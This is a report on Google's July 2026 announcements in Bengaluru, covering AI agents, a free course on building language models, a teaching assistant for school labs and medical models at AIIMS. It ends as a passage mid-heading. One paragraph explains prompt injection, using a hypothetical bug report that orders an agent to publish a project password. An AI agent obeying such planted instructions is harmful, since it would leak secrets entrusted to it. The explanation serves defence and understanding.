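# Google's July 2026 announcements on AI agents, education and health in India

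## The Bengaluru event and what Google announced

Google I/O Connect India is an annual one-day conference for software developers in Bengaluru, the centre of India's technology industry. Google holds it about two months after Google I/O, its main developer conference, so that Indian programmers can work with the tools presented there. The 2026 edition, the fourth by Google's count, took place on 14 July at the Bangalore International Exhibition Centre. *Google I/O Connect 2026*, a notice published beforehand by the training site Internshala, listed four tracks: AI, Android, Chrome and cloud computing. More than 1,500 developers attended, according to Entrepreneur India's *Google I/O Connect India 2026* (2026), and eight Indian companies showed what they had made with Google's technology, including the insurance marketplace Policybazaar and the bus-ticket seller redBus.

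Google also announced tools, training programmes and partnerships that day, many of them for people who do not write software, such as schoolteachers, patients, and speakers of Bhojpuri or Maithili. In a speech to the audience, D.K. Shivakumar, the chief minister of Karnataka, whose capital is Bengaluru, credited Google with widening access to the internet and digital services in India, according to IANS's *Google launches new AI tools, partnerships to support India's AI ecosystem* (2026). Two executives made the company's case: Manish Gupta, senior director for India and the Asia-Pacific region at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, and Preeti Lobana, Google's country manager for India.

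The two previous editions had leaned more towards models and programming tools. In 2024 Google grouped its announcements under "multimodal, multilingual, and mobile", meaning models that handle text, images and sound; speech data and tests for Indian languages; and AI compact enough to run on a phone. It gave only an early look at AI agents. In 2025 the emphasis moved to open models, tools that write and test code for app developers, and training in game development. Google (2025) put attendance at about 1,800, somewhat above the 2026 figure. In *Google I/O Connect India 2025 Big Announcements*, Mukesh (2025) listed the processing of Gemini 2.5 Flash in Indian data centres first among that year's highlights. Schools, hospitals and computer security made up far more of the announcements in 2026.

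### Models, agents and prompt injection

Nearly everything in the package uses language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage. It produces an answer, a translation or a computer program by making many such predictions in a row. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts in small steps to improve the predictions. Gemma 2, which Google released to developers in 2024, came in versions with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters. A multimodal model also takes in pictures or sound, so a doctor can give it a photograph of a skin patch along with a written question.

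Companies let others use their models in two main ways. With a proprietary model, such as Google's Gemini, the company keeps the weights private, and customers reach the model through an app or a paid connection to the machines that hold it. With an open model, the company publishes the weights. Anybody with suitable hardware can then download the model, change it, and run it without sending data to the company, so a hospital can keep its patients' records on its own computers. Google's open family is Gemma, which it built from the same research as Gemini, and MedGemma is the medical version. Google publishes the finished weights of these models but not all of their training data. A bank that wants to use Gemini has to arrange with Google where the computation happens, and one item in the July package consists of such arrangements.

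Developers usually adapt an open model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples, such as a few thousand medical questions in Kannada with good answers. For each example, the training software compares the model's output with the answer in the set and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the two closer. The model keeps most of its general ability and improves at the special task, at a small fraction of the cost of training a new model. By 2024, developers had already made Navarasa, a Gemma variant for Indian languages.

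An AI agent is software in which a language model plans and takes actions through tools, instead of only answering questions. Google's *Building the safety foundations for India’s agentic future* (2026) says software can now "interpret intent, use tools and take action autonomously". An agent does this in a loop. At the 2024 event, Google released Project Oscar, a reference design for an agent that helps volunteers maintain open-source software. As an example of that kind of work, suppose a volunteer who maintains a free mapping program wants an agent to check whether each new bug report describes a fault that someone has already reported.

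1. Reading. The agent's software gives the model the volunteer's instruction, the new report ("map freezes when I zoom in") and a list of the tools on offer: a search of old reports and a function that posts a comment.
2. Planning. The model writes out a next step, here a search for "freeze" and "zoom".
3. Calling a tool. The surrounding software runs that search and adds the results to the text that the model has to work from.
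4. Checking the result. The model compares the old reports with the new one. If none fits, it goes back to the second step and tries other words, perhaps "hangs" and "scroll wheel". If one does fit, it calls the comment function to post a link to the older report, confirms that the comment has appeared, and stops.

The model only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software carries out some of that text as commands and returns the results to the model, which then produces more text. Longer tasks use more tools and repeat this loop many more times.

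The agent is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads so that it will follow them. Ordinary chatbots have this weakness in a much milder form. The model receives the volunteer's instruction and the stranger's bug report as one run of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which parts it should obey. A hostile user could therefore end a bug report by ordering the agent to post the project's password in a public comment. The harm depends on what the agent can access. An attacker gains little if the agent can only search and comment and has no password, but could do far more harm through an agent with access to a mailbox or bank account. Developers can make the model harder to fool or restrict what a fooled agent can do. The agent-security tools that Google brought to Bengaluru mostly restrict what the agent can do.

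### The case for an "agentic era"

In 2026 Google called all this "agentic". *I/O 2026* (2026), the text of chief executive Sundar Pichai's speech at the company's main conference in May, has the heading "Welcome to the agentic Gemini era". On the day of the speech, Google (2026) told developers that it had moved from AI that assists people to agents that handle complex tasks independently.

Lobana applied the idea to India. In an argument that Entrepreneur India printed in full, she said that Indian developers are putting AI to use faster than developers almost anywhere else, while AI is moving "from answering queries to securely executing tasks". She said these developers need infrastructure and "guardrails" from Google so that they can expand safely, and she presented the whole package, from cloud systems for regulated industries to tools for clinics and classrooms, as meeting that need.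 Google made the security case in its post on safety, arguing that once software acts on its own, a check just before launch comes too late, and developers have to design protection in from the first day.

Gupta said that progress in AI can be seen in how people benefit from it, not only in the number of parameters in a model. He gave India as an example of a country adopting AI at every level, "from local merchants to national health initiatives".

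Lobana offered no figures for how quickly Indian developers deploy AI, and no comparison with other countries. Gupta's standard is more useful because it can be applied to Google's own package, though Google presented little evidence that day that the package met it. The safety post has one set of results from an Indian business. STAN, a gaming and social platform, used Gemini's safety tools to moderate audio automatically. Google reported that STAN had processed more than 200,000 hours of speech in local languages, widened its coverage fourteenfold, cut errors by 90 per cent and raised user retention by 23 per cent. Those are large effects, but Google did not explain how the errors were counted, or how much of the gain in retention came from moderation rather than other changes to the platform.

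The slogan also fits the contents loosely. Three of the ten parts deal mainly with agents: a secure environment for running them, a cybersecurity agent and related research, and a group of technical standards. Two more involve agents less directly. Google offered companies a Gemini model through its platform for building agents, and it opened an accelerator to startups that develop them. The teaching assistant, the medical models, the health record app and the new languages are applications of language models in the older sense, and the free course teaches how to build such models. Hsiao (2026), in *Google pushes India from AI demos to daily deployment*, described the event as reframing Google's India strategy around everyday use of AI, which fits the school and hospital items better than "agentic" does.

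*AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents* (Chatterjee, 2026) asked in September whether India was ready for agents. It cited a warning from the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, that AI could enable cyberattacks, fraud and manipulation, and experts who wanted stronger safeguards, testing and rules on accountability. Most of those measures are the state's responsibility, so a supplier's guardrails may not be enough. In late October, Lobana called AI an "economic equaliser" that would help small and medium-sized businesses, according to Rediff's *How Google Sees AI Driving India's Economic Growth* (2026).

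### The ten parts of the package

The primary sources for what Google announced are three blog posts and a press statement. Google's *Deepening our commitment to India’s AI ambition* is the main post and covers education, health, languages and cloud services. The post on safety covers cybersecurity and agents, and Google's *A Full-Stack Engine for India’s Startups* covers support for founders and app developers. Odisha Diary's *Google I/O Connect India 2026* (2026) opens with the press statement, and Telangana Today's *Google launches AI initiatives to boost innovation in India* (2026), a report by the news agency PTI, quotes it at length. Most of the news coverage repeats these texts, so newspapers that report the same fact are usually not independent sources. Google's own texts sometimes disagree. Google gave the total number of Indian languages and dialects that its voice assistant supports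 as 25 in the statement and "over 25" in the main post. It described its agreements with two engineering institutes as research on the safety of agents in the statement, but in the safety post as work on online scams and on protecting firmware, the low-level software that starts up a device.

| Part of the package | Partners | Intended users | Status on 14 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Research Foundations, a free 56-hour course on building language models | Indian Institute of Science; NASSCOM, the software industry's association; AVPN, a network of social investors | Students and AI developers | Available; the Institute had begun to use it |
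| ATL Saathi, a Gemini assistant for lessons in school laboratories | Atal Innovation Mission, a government programme | Teachers | First rollout, to 100 schools during 2026; 10,000 schools a stated aim |
| MedGemma models for leprosy and for sexual and reproductive health | All India Institute of Medical Sciences (AIIMS), Delhi | Patients and health workers, then developers | In development; release to developers a stated aim |
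| Aarogya Setu 2.0, a health record app that uses Google's open models | National Health Authority, a government body | The general public | Already built, by the Authority |
| Gemini Live, for spoken and written conversation in more than 25 Indian languages and dialects | None named | Speakers of those languages | Available |
| Gemini on machines inside India | None named | Companies, regulated industries and public bodies | Available |
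| CAPSEM, which runs each AI agent in its own simulated computer | None named | Startups that build agents | Open-source release announced |
| Sec-Gemini v3, a cybersecurity agent, and research on cyber defence | The online retailer Flipkart, as a tester; the Indian Institutes of Technology (IIT) in Delhi and Madras | Security teams in government and business | Limited testing; research agreements |
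| Standards for logins, for exchanges between agents and for payments by agents | None named in India | Developers of websites and agents | Wider adoption a stated aim |
| Support for startups and training for app developers | Antler, a venture investor; T-Hub, a startup centre in Hyderabad; three state governments, among others | Founders and developers | Three accelerator programmes opening; training for 10,000 developers a stated aim |

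The entries in the last column vary widely. Anybody in India with a suitable device could start the course that day or speak to Gemini in Bhojpuri. A company's security staff could use Sec-Gemini only if Google had chosen the company as a tester, and nobody could use the leprosy models yet because researchers at AIIMS were still developing them. For the health record app, Google was reporting what a public body had done with models that were already free to download. Alongside the ten parts, Google published an estimate that its Play store and Android had generated about $60 billion for app publishers and the wider Indian economy in 2025.

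According to Free Press Journal's *Google Unveils AI Initiatives Across Education & Health* (2026), the announcements largely extended existing partnerships and pilot programmes rather than introducing entirely new products. Earlier announcements support this for many of the items. AIIMS already had MedGemma applications for skin disease and for directing outpatients to the right department. On 15 January, *From Seed to Scale* (Lobana, 2026) had presented the Market Access Program, which introduces startups to large corporate customers. *Google Expands AI Footprint at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Mohammed) had reported a plan to bring AI tools to 10,000 schools, the same number Google now gave as its eventual target for ATL Saathi.

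The judgement holds less well for security. The newspaper's opening summary of the package lists education, healthcare, language access and enterprise cloud, but not security. Yet Google presented the open-source release of CAPSEM and the agreements with the two IITs as new that day. ATL Saathi is also a new tool, but it is part of an existing partnership.

The newspaper also picked out details that Google had left vague. Google said the course had more than 38,000 enrolments worldwide, but not how many were in India. It set no timetable for ATL Saathi beyond the first 100 schools, and it did not explain when or on what terms developers would get the AIIMS models. Writing six days after the event in *Google Expands AI Education and Agentic AI Support in India*, Chakraborty (2026) listed three things to watch next: the spread of ATL Saathi beyond those 100 schools, the number of institutions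 that take up the course, and what Indian companies do with Google's localisation and safety measures in working AI systems.

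## The free course on building language models

Google brought AI Research Foundations to Bengaluru about nine months after its launch. Google DeepMind developed the curriculum with academics and teaching specialists at University College London and opened it to the public in October 2025, according to Blockchain News' *Free AI Research Foundations Curriculum by Google DeepMind and UCL*. Google planned to release the eight courses one after another, according to Google's *AI Research Foundations* (2025), the page that holds the code for the exercises. In October 2025, the sign-up page, Google DeepMind's *AI Research Foundations*, listed only five items. More courses followed in March 2026. Eusebe and Yeh (2026), in *Broadening advanced AI education across Africa*, presented them as help for Africa, which has a fifth of the world's people but makes 1.8 per cent of the contributions to AI research.

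The July announcement gave Indian students new routes to a course that was already free to anyone with an internet connection. Much of the material still reflects its African launch, for which Google adapted it with the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS). The data sets Sarda noted while taking the first two courses include 110,000 labelled tweets in 14 African languages (*Deepmind AI Research Foundations Part 1*). A later lesson covers how AI's use of energy, water and minerals affects African communities. Google's main July post does not mention an Indian edition.

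### From a small model to a final project

The fullest public outline is AIMS South Africa's *The programme*, written for African universities that plan to teach the material. The courses build up to the transformer, the type of neural network behind Gemini and almost every other current language model, and then cover methods for adapting one.

| Course | Hours online | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|
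| 1. Build Your Own Small Language Model | 6 | Trains a small transformer and compares it with a simpler model that only counts word sequences |
| 2. Represent Your Language Data | 4 | Cuts text into units a model can process and prepares a data set |
| 3. Design and Train Neural Networks | 4 | Trains simple networks to sort examples into classes, and stops them from merely memorising the examples |
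| 4. Discover the Transformer Architecture | 4 | Writes the code for attention, which lets a model weigh the earlier words when it predicts the next one |
| 5. Fine-tune Your Model | 8 | Adapts a trained model, first by changing all its weights and then by a cheaper method |
| 6. Align Your Model | 5 | Trains a second model on people's preferences and uses its scores to improve the first |
| 7. Accelerate Your Model | 7 | Estimates how much memory and computation a model needs, and reduces both |
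| 8. Capstone Project | 20 or more | Builds and deploys a model that holds a dialogue, classifies texts or summarises them |

These hours add up to at least 58, close to the 56 that Google gives, and the final project takes more than a third of them. The figure is for a well-prepared learner. AIMS South Africa recommends a working knowledge of linear algebra, calculus, probability and Python programming, and says the ideal student is in the last two years of a science or engineering degree.

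Low-Rank Adaptation, the fine-tuning method in the fifth course that needs less computing power, illustrates the level of the material. A model stores its weights in large tables. If a table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all one million weights. Low-Rank Adaptation keeps those weights fixed and trains two smaller tables, of 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000. The software then adds their product to the original table. This leaves 16,000 numbers to train instead of a million, so a modest machine may be enough.

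Each course also covers research practice or ethics. Learners write a problem statement about something in their own community, document where a data set came from, and list the people a project would affect. Sarda's notes include a session on the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whether to divert a runaway train. The session leads to the finding that language models answer moral dilemmas differently in different languages.

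The first graded test, Google DeepMind's *Train a Small Language Model (Challenge Lab)*, is more basic. The learner works for a fictional startup that wants a model to write children's stories in Arabic. Most of the program is already written, and the learner has one hour to fill in the gaps in code that splits Arabic text into characters, generates text from counts of character sequences, and cuts the stories into pieces for training. Software marks the result.

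### Splitting words into tokens

A language model works on numbers, so software must first cut the text into units called tokens and give each one a number. If the tokens are whole words, the model has no entry for a word that was missing from its training text. Single characters avoid that problem, but they make the sequence several times longer and mean little on their own. Most models use something in between. Byte-pair encoding, for example, starts from the smallest units and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. In *cs336 bpe tokenizer*, fredchyan traces it to a data-compression method that Philip Gage published in 1994.

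A small example that can be done by hand uses 14 words: "test" five times, "desert" four times, "tests" three times and "best" twice. The words contain 67 letters in total, and the six different letters among them form the starting vocabulary. The software counts every pair of neighbouring letters. The pair "es" occurs once in each word, for a total of 14, while "st" occurs 10 times, "te" 8 times and no other pair more than 4 times. The software therefore adds "es" to the vocabulary, replaces the two letters with it wherever they appear together, and counts again.

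| Round | Pair joined | Occurrences | Tokens in the vocabulary | Length of the text in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 6 | 67 |
| 1 | e + s | 14 | 7 | 53 |
| 2 | es + t | 10 | 8 | 43 |
| 3 | t + est | 8 | 9 | 35 |

After three rounds "test" is a single token and "tests" is two, "test" and "s". The word "rests", which does not occur in the sample, comes out as "r", "est" and "s". (The version that Sarda describes also marks the end of each word.)

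The designer has to decide how many rounds to run. More rounds shorten the tokenized text but enlarge the vocabulary, and the model must store a separate list of numbers for every token. With 512 numbers each, 50,000 tokens require 25.6 million parameters. Some of those tokens will also be so rare in the training text that the model learns little about them.

This choice matters a good deal for Indian languages. Many tokenizers start from bytes, the small units in which computers store text, and each character in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, takes three bytes. The greeting "namaste" has six such characters, so a tokenizer that had learned its pairs only from English would split it into 18 single-byte tokens, whereas "hello" usually takes one. Commercial tokenizers are trained on some Hindi and do better than that. But customers generally pay by the token, so any remaining gap makes the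 same conversation more expensive in Hindi. Sarda's notes call this effect the "tokenizer tax" and give the remedy as training a tokenizer on text in the relevant language, which a student who has finished the second course should be able to try.

### Three routes to Indian learners

The Indian Institute of Science, one of the country's leading research universities, was already using the curriculum, but Google did not say in which degree programmes or for how many students. Universities can build the courses into their own teaching and track each learner's progress on Google Skills, the company's training site.

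As of July, NASSCOM had promised but not yet begun to offer the curriculum on FutureSkills Prime, a training platform it runs with India's IT ministry. Free Press Journal's *Indian Govt's FutureSkills PRIME Programme Benefits 15.78 Lakh Learners* (2025; a lakh is 100,000) reported more than 500 courses on the platform. Bose's *Government surpasses digital literacy goal* (2025) reported about 2.28 million enrolments.

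The third route is through AVPN and a fund from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. The fund began in 2024 with training for workers and small businesses across Asia and the Pacific, much of it elementary. The Indian example in a January 2026 release carried by the news agency AAP was a project that teaches members of self-help groups to use AI tools. Google.org then added $10 million for education, and Google's *Putting educators at the center of AI learning* set a target of 4.7 million learners and educators in 19 countries. That is roughly $2 a person, which might pay for a short introduction to chatbots but is unlikely to pay for a taught course that includes calculus.

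Google.org's African programme is much more concentrated. Eusebe and Yeh put its funding at $4 million, and AIMS South Africa expects it to reach 30 universities by 2028, which is about $133,000 each. Lecturers complete half of the courses online, then practise teaching the material at a week-long workshop with all costs covered. Their universities receive grants to deliver it. For India, Google's July post gives neither a sum nor the names of AVPN's local partners. Indian lecturers may yet get similar help, but at that point Google had promised only that AVPN and its partners would deliver the training.

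### Enrolments and completions

Free Press Journal reported Google's 38,000 enrolments as 38,000 learners, but the number of learners may be much lower. Google Skills lists the curriculum as eight separate courses, and Google did not say whether a person who takes all eight counts once or eight times. If everyone took all eight and Google counted each one, the total would represent 4,750 people. Google also said learners had found the curriculum useful for their professional development, but did not say how many it had asked.

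Enrolment is a poor measure of learning, because most people who sign up for free online courses do not finish them. The best recent Indian evidence comes from four AI courses that the government launched in July 2025. TelecomLive's *Only 13% of 2.3 lakh enrolled learners in govt’s AI courses certified* reported that about 29,800 of 230,000 learners had earned certificates, which officials called normal by world standards for free, open platforms. At the same rate, Google's 38,000 enrolments would produce about 4,900 completions. The true number could easily be lower, because the curriculum requires university mathematics and ends in a 20-hour project.

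Completion rates also depend heavily on who is counted at the start. In July 2024, IANS's *Over 18.56 lakh sign up for IT Ministry's skilling initiative* reported 337,000 completions on FutureSkills Prime, about 18 per cent of everyone who had signed up to the site. In Jammu and Kashmir the figure was 57 per cent, according to Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir Records 6,339 Enrolments Under FutureSkills PRIME, 3,630 Certified*. That rate is based on people "enrolled or trained" in a course, which presumably excludes those who opened an account and never chose one. The official national figures are also slow to change. In December 2025 a minister gave parliament the same sign-up and completion totals as in July 2024, Lokmat Times reported, though Bose had found a much higher enrolment figure months earlier.

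People finish more often when they have a teacher and a timetable. India's main scheme for short vocational courses, many of them taught in training centres, certified about 70 per cent of the 2.7 million people it enrolled over three years, according to the education site Careers360. The comparison is rough because the subjects and students are very different, but it suggests that a few dozen universities teaching AI Research Foundations for credit would do more than a large rise in online enrolments. Completion rates also don't measure what people learn before they leave, such as those who stop after the second course.

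The certificates are weaker evidence of a learner's knowledge than they seem. According to Google DeepMind's *Train A Small Language Model*, a learner can skip the teaching and go straight to the one-hour test for the first badge. A person with some programming experience, or a good AI coding assistant, could fill the gaps in the test notebook without understanding much about language models. An employer would learn more from the final project, where the learner has to choose a research question and defend the result.

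### Research talent and dependence on Google

The argument for the course is that it teaches people to build and modify language models, while most free AI training only teaches people to use them. Chakraborty saw this as its main contribution, when Indian organisations are looking for developers who can build systems for local needs. India's government reaches fewer people at this level, supporting 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates in AI, according to its press office, the Press Information Bureau. A free curriculum with ready-made exercises could help a college that has capable students but no staff who have trained a language model.

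There is less evidence on what employers want. The Press Information Bureau cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, which put the annual growth of AI hiring in India at about 33 per cent, the fastest in the world. That figure is more than a year old and does not separate people who train models from the probably larger number who build products on existing ones. The rest of Google's July package is mainly for the second group. A hospital or an insurer that adapts an open model needs the skills in the fifth course and has little reason to train a model from scratch. The first four courses matter more to future researchers, who will need much more than 56 hours of study.

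One objection, which has some merit, is that Google is training India's developers on its own platform. Learners take the graded tests inside Google Cloud, through temporary accounts, and earn Google Cloud badges. The exercises use Keras and JAX, programming libraries that Google maintains, and Sarda's notes show the tokenizer of Google's Gemma. A student who finishes will be familiar with Google Cloud and may well choose it for a first project at work.

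But the course teaches techniques, such as byte-pair encoding, attention and Low-Rank Adaptation, that work the same way on any company's machines. Google has also released the course's more than 40 practical notebooks under licences that let anybody copy, change and redistribute them, even commercially. An Indian university could replace the Arabic stories with Tamil ones, run everything on its own computers and award its own credits, though it would lose the automatic marking and the badges.

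Universities may find it harder to do without Google's money. The company has supported 166 Indian doctoral students through its fellowships, and Google.org has divided $8 million among four government-founded AI centres, including one at the Indian Institute of Science, according to BioVoice's *Google showcases India research driving AI impact across healthcare, agriculture & sustainability*. This does not show that the Institute took up the course because of the funding. *Google's $5 million support for IIT Kharagpur* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that Pichai announced another $5 million in November 2026 for AI research and training at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kharagpur. The money is to fund work on Indian languages, agriculture, materials science and educational technology.

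## ATL Saathi, an assistant for teachers in school laboratories

ATL Saathi (*saathi* is Hindi for "companion") is a Google web application that uses Gemini to help teachers prepare sessions in Atal Tinkering Labs, school workshops where pupils build gadgets. Few schoolteachers have studied electronics. The labs belong to the Atal Innovation Mission, which NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, started in 2016 to encourage invention and entrepreneurship.

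### Ten thousand school workshops

A lab has electronics kits, sensors, robotics equipment, 3D printers and mechanical tools, according to the Press Information Bureau's *From Classrooms to Creation Labs* (2025). Pupils in classes 6 to 12, roughly ages 11 to 18, use them to make prototypes such as farm tools and health devices. The Ministry of Planning told parliament that each school receives a grant of 2 million rupees (a little over $20,000) over five years. Half of it comes at the start, for equipment, laptops and repairs to the room.

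The network grew quickly to 9,606 funded labs by January 2022, but added only about 400 more by 2025. Parliament's Standing Committee on Finance noted that the Mission had spent 62 per cent of its 2023–24 budget while the government redesigned the programme, and that the delay had held back new labs. Kumar, in *India Crosses 10,000 Atal Tinkering Labs, Govt Plans 50,000 More*, put total payments to schools at 13.9 billion rupees, or about 1.4 million per lab. The government now plans another 50,000 labs in government schools over five years. Careers360 reported that the government proposed to spend 32 billion rupees on them in 2026–27, up from 5 billion the year before.

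Officials say more than 11 million pupils are actively engaged in the labs, or about 1,100 per lab. The most detailed survey, Athena Infonomics' *Assessment of Atal Tinkering Labs*, suggests a much lower figure. The Mission commissioned the consultancy to visit 508 schools in 2023, and the analysis covers 493 of them. In 2022–23 these schools had, on average, fewer than 400 pupils enrolled in the lab and fewer than 900 in all eligible classes combined. The official total may include pupils who have since left.

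The Ministry of Planning has also cited the survey in parliament as its study of how the labs affect children, though it is weak evidence of those effects. Sixty-nine per cent of schools said more pupils went on to study science after the lab opened, but the answers came from principals and the teachers who run the labs, and there was no comparison group of schools without a lab. The survey is much better evidence about staffing and timetables.

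### Who runs a lab

Each lab should have one responsible teacher, whose official title is "ATL in-charge". Most of these teachers have ordinary classes as well.

| Staffing of the lab | Share of labs | Share of the teacher's school time spent on the lab | Labs with an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-charge who works only on the lab | 21% | 92% | 57% |
| In-charge who also teaches other classes | 77% | 28% | 54% |
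| No in-charge; other teachers manage | 2% | 29% | 18% |

In August 2026 the planning minister, Rao Inderjit Singh, told the upper house of parliament that the government knew of no staff shortage in the labs, according to Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir Has 127 Atal Tinkering Labs, Centre Says No Shortage*. All 127 labs in Jammu and Kashmir had reported an in-charge. The survey is consistent with the minister's answer, since nearly every lab has a named in-charge. But in 53 per cent of the schools that Athena Infonomics visited, only one teacher took any part in the lab, so the lab could become inaccessible when that teacher was away. One volunteer mentor had seen a lab decline after its in-charge moved to another school. Schools may pay the in-charge an allowance of up to 5,000 rupees, but only about a quarter paid any allowance.

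Only about 61 per cent of in-charges had attended any training for the lab. Among schools that had sent teachers, about a fifth said the venue was too far away, and nearly as many said the topics were too difficult. Most in-charges had a background in science, but fewer than one in ten had studied electronics or engineering. The Mission's volunteer mentors are meant to help. Its records showed a mentor for 88 per cent of the labs visited, but only 41 per cent of those schools could confirm that they had one.

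Training in person is also expensive. The IT company Capgemini's five-year programme, which included 120 labs and 14 community innovation centres, cost 115.5 million rupees, according to its *Teacher Training for Atal Tinkering Labs-Niti Aayog* (2026). The Mission has a similarly named scheme for human support, ATL Sarthi, which groups neighbouring labs and links them to local institutions. It began in Telangana in April with 379 labs, according to IANS's *NITI Aayog launches ATL Sarthi, Mentor India Academy to deepen school‑level innovation*.

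Teachers can open the assistant at any hour, which addresses the problem of a distant venue and may help with the difficult topics. It does little about money for parts or about timetabling, even though 45 per cent of labs had no fixed place in the timetable. Two-thirds of schools said they needed more funding. Nearly half of the private schools had found some elsewhere, compared with about 15 per cent of government schools. The next 50,000 labs will go to government schools.

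### From a pupil's problem to an experiment

*Empowering India's next generation of innovators with ATL Saathi* (Ajjarapu and Dhar, 2026) describes the application's two main parts. One trains teachers with summaries, diagrams, short videos and quizzes on 12 core modules of the labs' curriculum, in place of long training videos. The training and curriculum materials are in NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions from a chosen set of documents. Tools of this kind find passages relevant to a question and add them to the model's input, which makes invented answers less likely but doesn't rule them out.

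The other part of ATL Saathi plans projects for 10 of the modules. In what Google calls the "push" version, a teacher without a project in mind can ask for suggestions that suit the class and the curriculum. In the "pull" version, a pupil brings a problem, and Gemini 3.5 Flash produces assembly instructions, a wiring diagram and safety precautions for a project that addresses it.

Suppose a girl in class 8 notices that the water tank on the school roof overflows every morning. Her teacher, who studied biology, types the problem into ATL Saathi and asks for something the class can build. A reasonable plan would use an Arduino Uno (a small programmable circuit board common in school kits), a buzzer, and a sensor that sends out a pulse of sound too high to hear and times the echo. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second, so an echo that returns after 2.9 thousandths of a second has travelled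 about a metre in total, and the water is about half a metre below the sensor. The pupils program the board to sound the buzzer when that distance falls below 10 centimetres, and test it over a bucket before taking it to the roof. Sessions last 45 to 50 minutes and typically take place twice a week, so the wiring might fill one session and the programming and bucket test another.

The teacher still has to judge whether the plan is right. The echo wire on many of these sensors carries 5 volts. An Arduino Uno accepts that, but some other boards run on 3.3 volts, and the same wiring could damage them. The pupils may then ask for the pump to switch off automatically, which would bring mains electricity into the project. A physics teacher who knows some electronics would probably notice both problems, but the biology teacher might miss the first. Ajjarapu and Dhar give no figures for how often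 the instructions and diagrams are correct, and do not say whether a specialist reviews them. Safety measures also vary between labs. In 2023, 23 per cent of labs displayed fewer than four of the eight measures that the Mission asks for.

The assistant supports eight languages at first, but Google has not named them. It replies and produces materials in the language the teacher uses for the request. India's constitution lists 22 languages, so some teachers will have to work in a second language until Google adds more.

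Google says it started with teachers because its general approach to schools is "keeping the teacher in the lead". At the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Google DeepMind said it would also build an assistant for students, based on the national curriculum and with safety restrictions, and would bring Gemini into teachers' work. ATL Saathi partly fulfils the commitment to teachers. Starting with them makes sense for hardware projects, because an adult sees the wiring diagram before a 12-year-old connects a battery.

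Google also hopes that the assistant will greatly reduce teachers' administrative load. In the 2023 survey, 60 per cent of in-charges kept databases, documented activities and wrote reports, and the Mission encourages schools to upload information every month. The features Google has described would save time on preparation but do not cover this paperwork.

### The first 100 schools

The 100 schools in the 2026 rollout are 1 per cent of Google's eventual target, and will be less than 0.2 per cent of the total if the government opens all its new labs. Google and the Mission do not appear to have published any results, or a timetable for the other schools, by early December 2026.

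Giving schools access to ATL Saathi may not be enough to get teachers to use it. Labs submit their documents through an earlier online dashboard run by the Mission, but about a quarter of the schools in the survey had never logged in, and most of those said they saw no need to. Among the schools that had logged in, 42 per cent reported technical difficulties. ATL Saathi offers teachers more than a reporting form does, so use could well be higher. It runs on desktop computers, but that should be a small obstacle because Athena Infonomics found most labs well equipped with laptops and internet access.

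### Experiments with AI in teaching

*ChatGPT in Lesson Preparation* (National Foundation for Educational Research, 2024) reports the closest test of the planning half of ATL Saathi, a randomised trial in England with 259 science teachers of 11- to 13-year-olds in 68 schools. Teachers in half the schools received a guide to planning lessons with ChatGPT, and the others agreed to plan without generative AI. The ChatGPT group spent about 56 minutes a week planning for these classes, compared with 82 minutes in the other group, a saving of 31 per cent. A panel of teachers who did not know which group had produced the materials saw no noticeable difference in quality. The trial did not measure what pupils learned. Its participants were also science teachers planning ordinary science lessons, so they were better placed to spot mistakes than a biology teacher checking a circuit diagram would be.

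There is some evidence that less skilled teachers gain most from this kind of help. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in the United States with 900 online tutors and 1,800 school pupils. During lessons, the software suggested what the tutor could say next. Pupils whose tutors had it were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points among pupils of the lower-rated tutors. This is encouraging for a tool aimed at teachers working outside their own subject, though prompts during a mathematics lesson are very different from instructions for building a device.

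Giving the AI directly to pupils has had more mixed results. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly a thousand pupils in mathematics classes at a Turkish high school. Those who practised with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than pupils without one, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken without AI. A second version gave hints that teachers had helped to write, instead of full answers. It raised practice scores by 127 per cent and largely removed the harm, but these pupils did no better in the exam than those who had practised without AI. Bastani and colleagues attribute the harm to pupils using the ordinary chatbot as a crutch. These results support Google's decision to begin with teachers, and they mean the student assistant will need to be tested on what pupils can do without it.

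Evidence on how AI affects learning in general is limited. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple*, published by Education Week in November 2026, reported on a Stanford University review of 1,686 papers, of which only 52, or about 3 per cent, could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

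Google has run a randomised study in India, described in its paper *Powering India’s Next Generation with the Science of Learning*. Teachers at City Montessori School in Lucknow brought Guided Learning, a tutoring mode in the Gemini app, into mathematics classes for grades 8 and 9. The study tested a tutor for pupils, so even a large effect would be little evidence about ATL Saathi. The same design would be easy to use for ATL Saathi, however. The Mission has 10,000 labs and pilot places for 100, so it could choose the pilot schools at random and compare them with another 100 on planning time, finished projects and wiring errors. Google has not announced such a comparison, and the benefits it hopes for are ones teachers would report themselves.

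## Medical models at the All India Institute of Medical Sciences

The All India Institute of Medical Sciences (AIIMS) in Delhi is India's flagship public hospital and medical school. Its researchers are adapting MedGemma, Google's open medical model, to help patients and health workers recognise and manage leprosy, as well as sexual and reproductive health conditions. Google built ATL Saathi itself, but at AIIMS it mainly supplies the base model and some funding. The researchers have to gather medical examples, train the model on them and test whether it is safe to use with patients. They began with skin disease and outpatient triage, which directs arriving patients to the right department.

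### An image encoder joined to a language model

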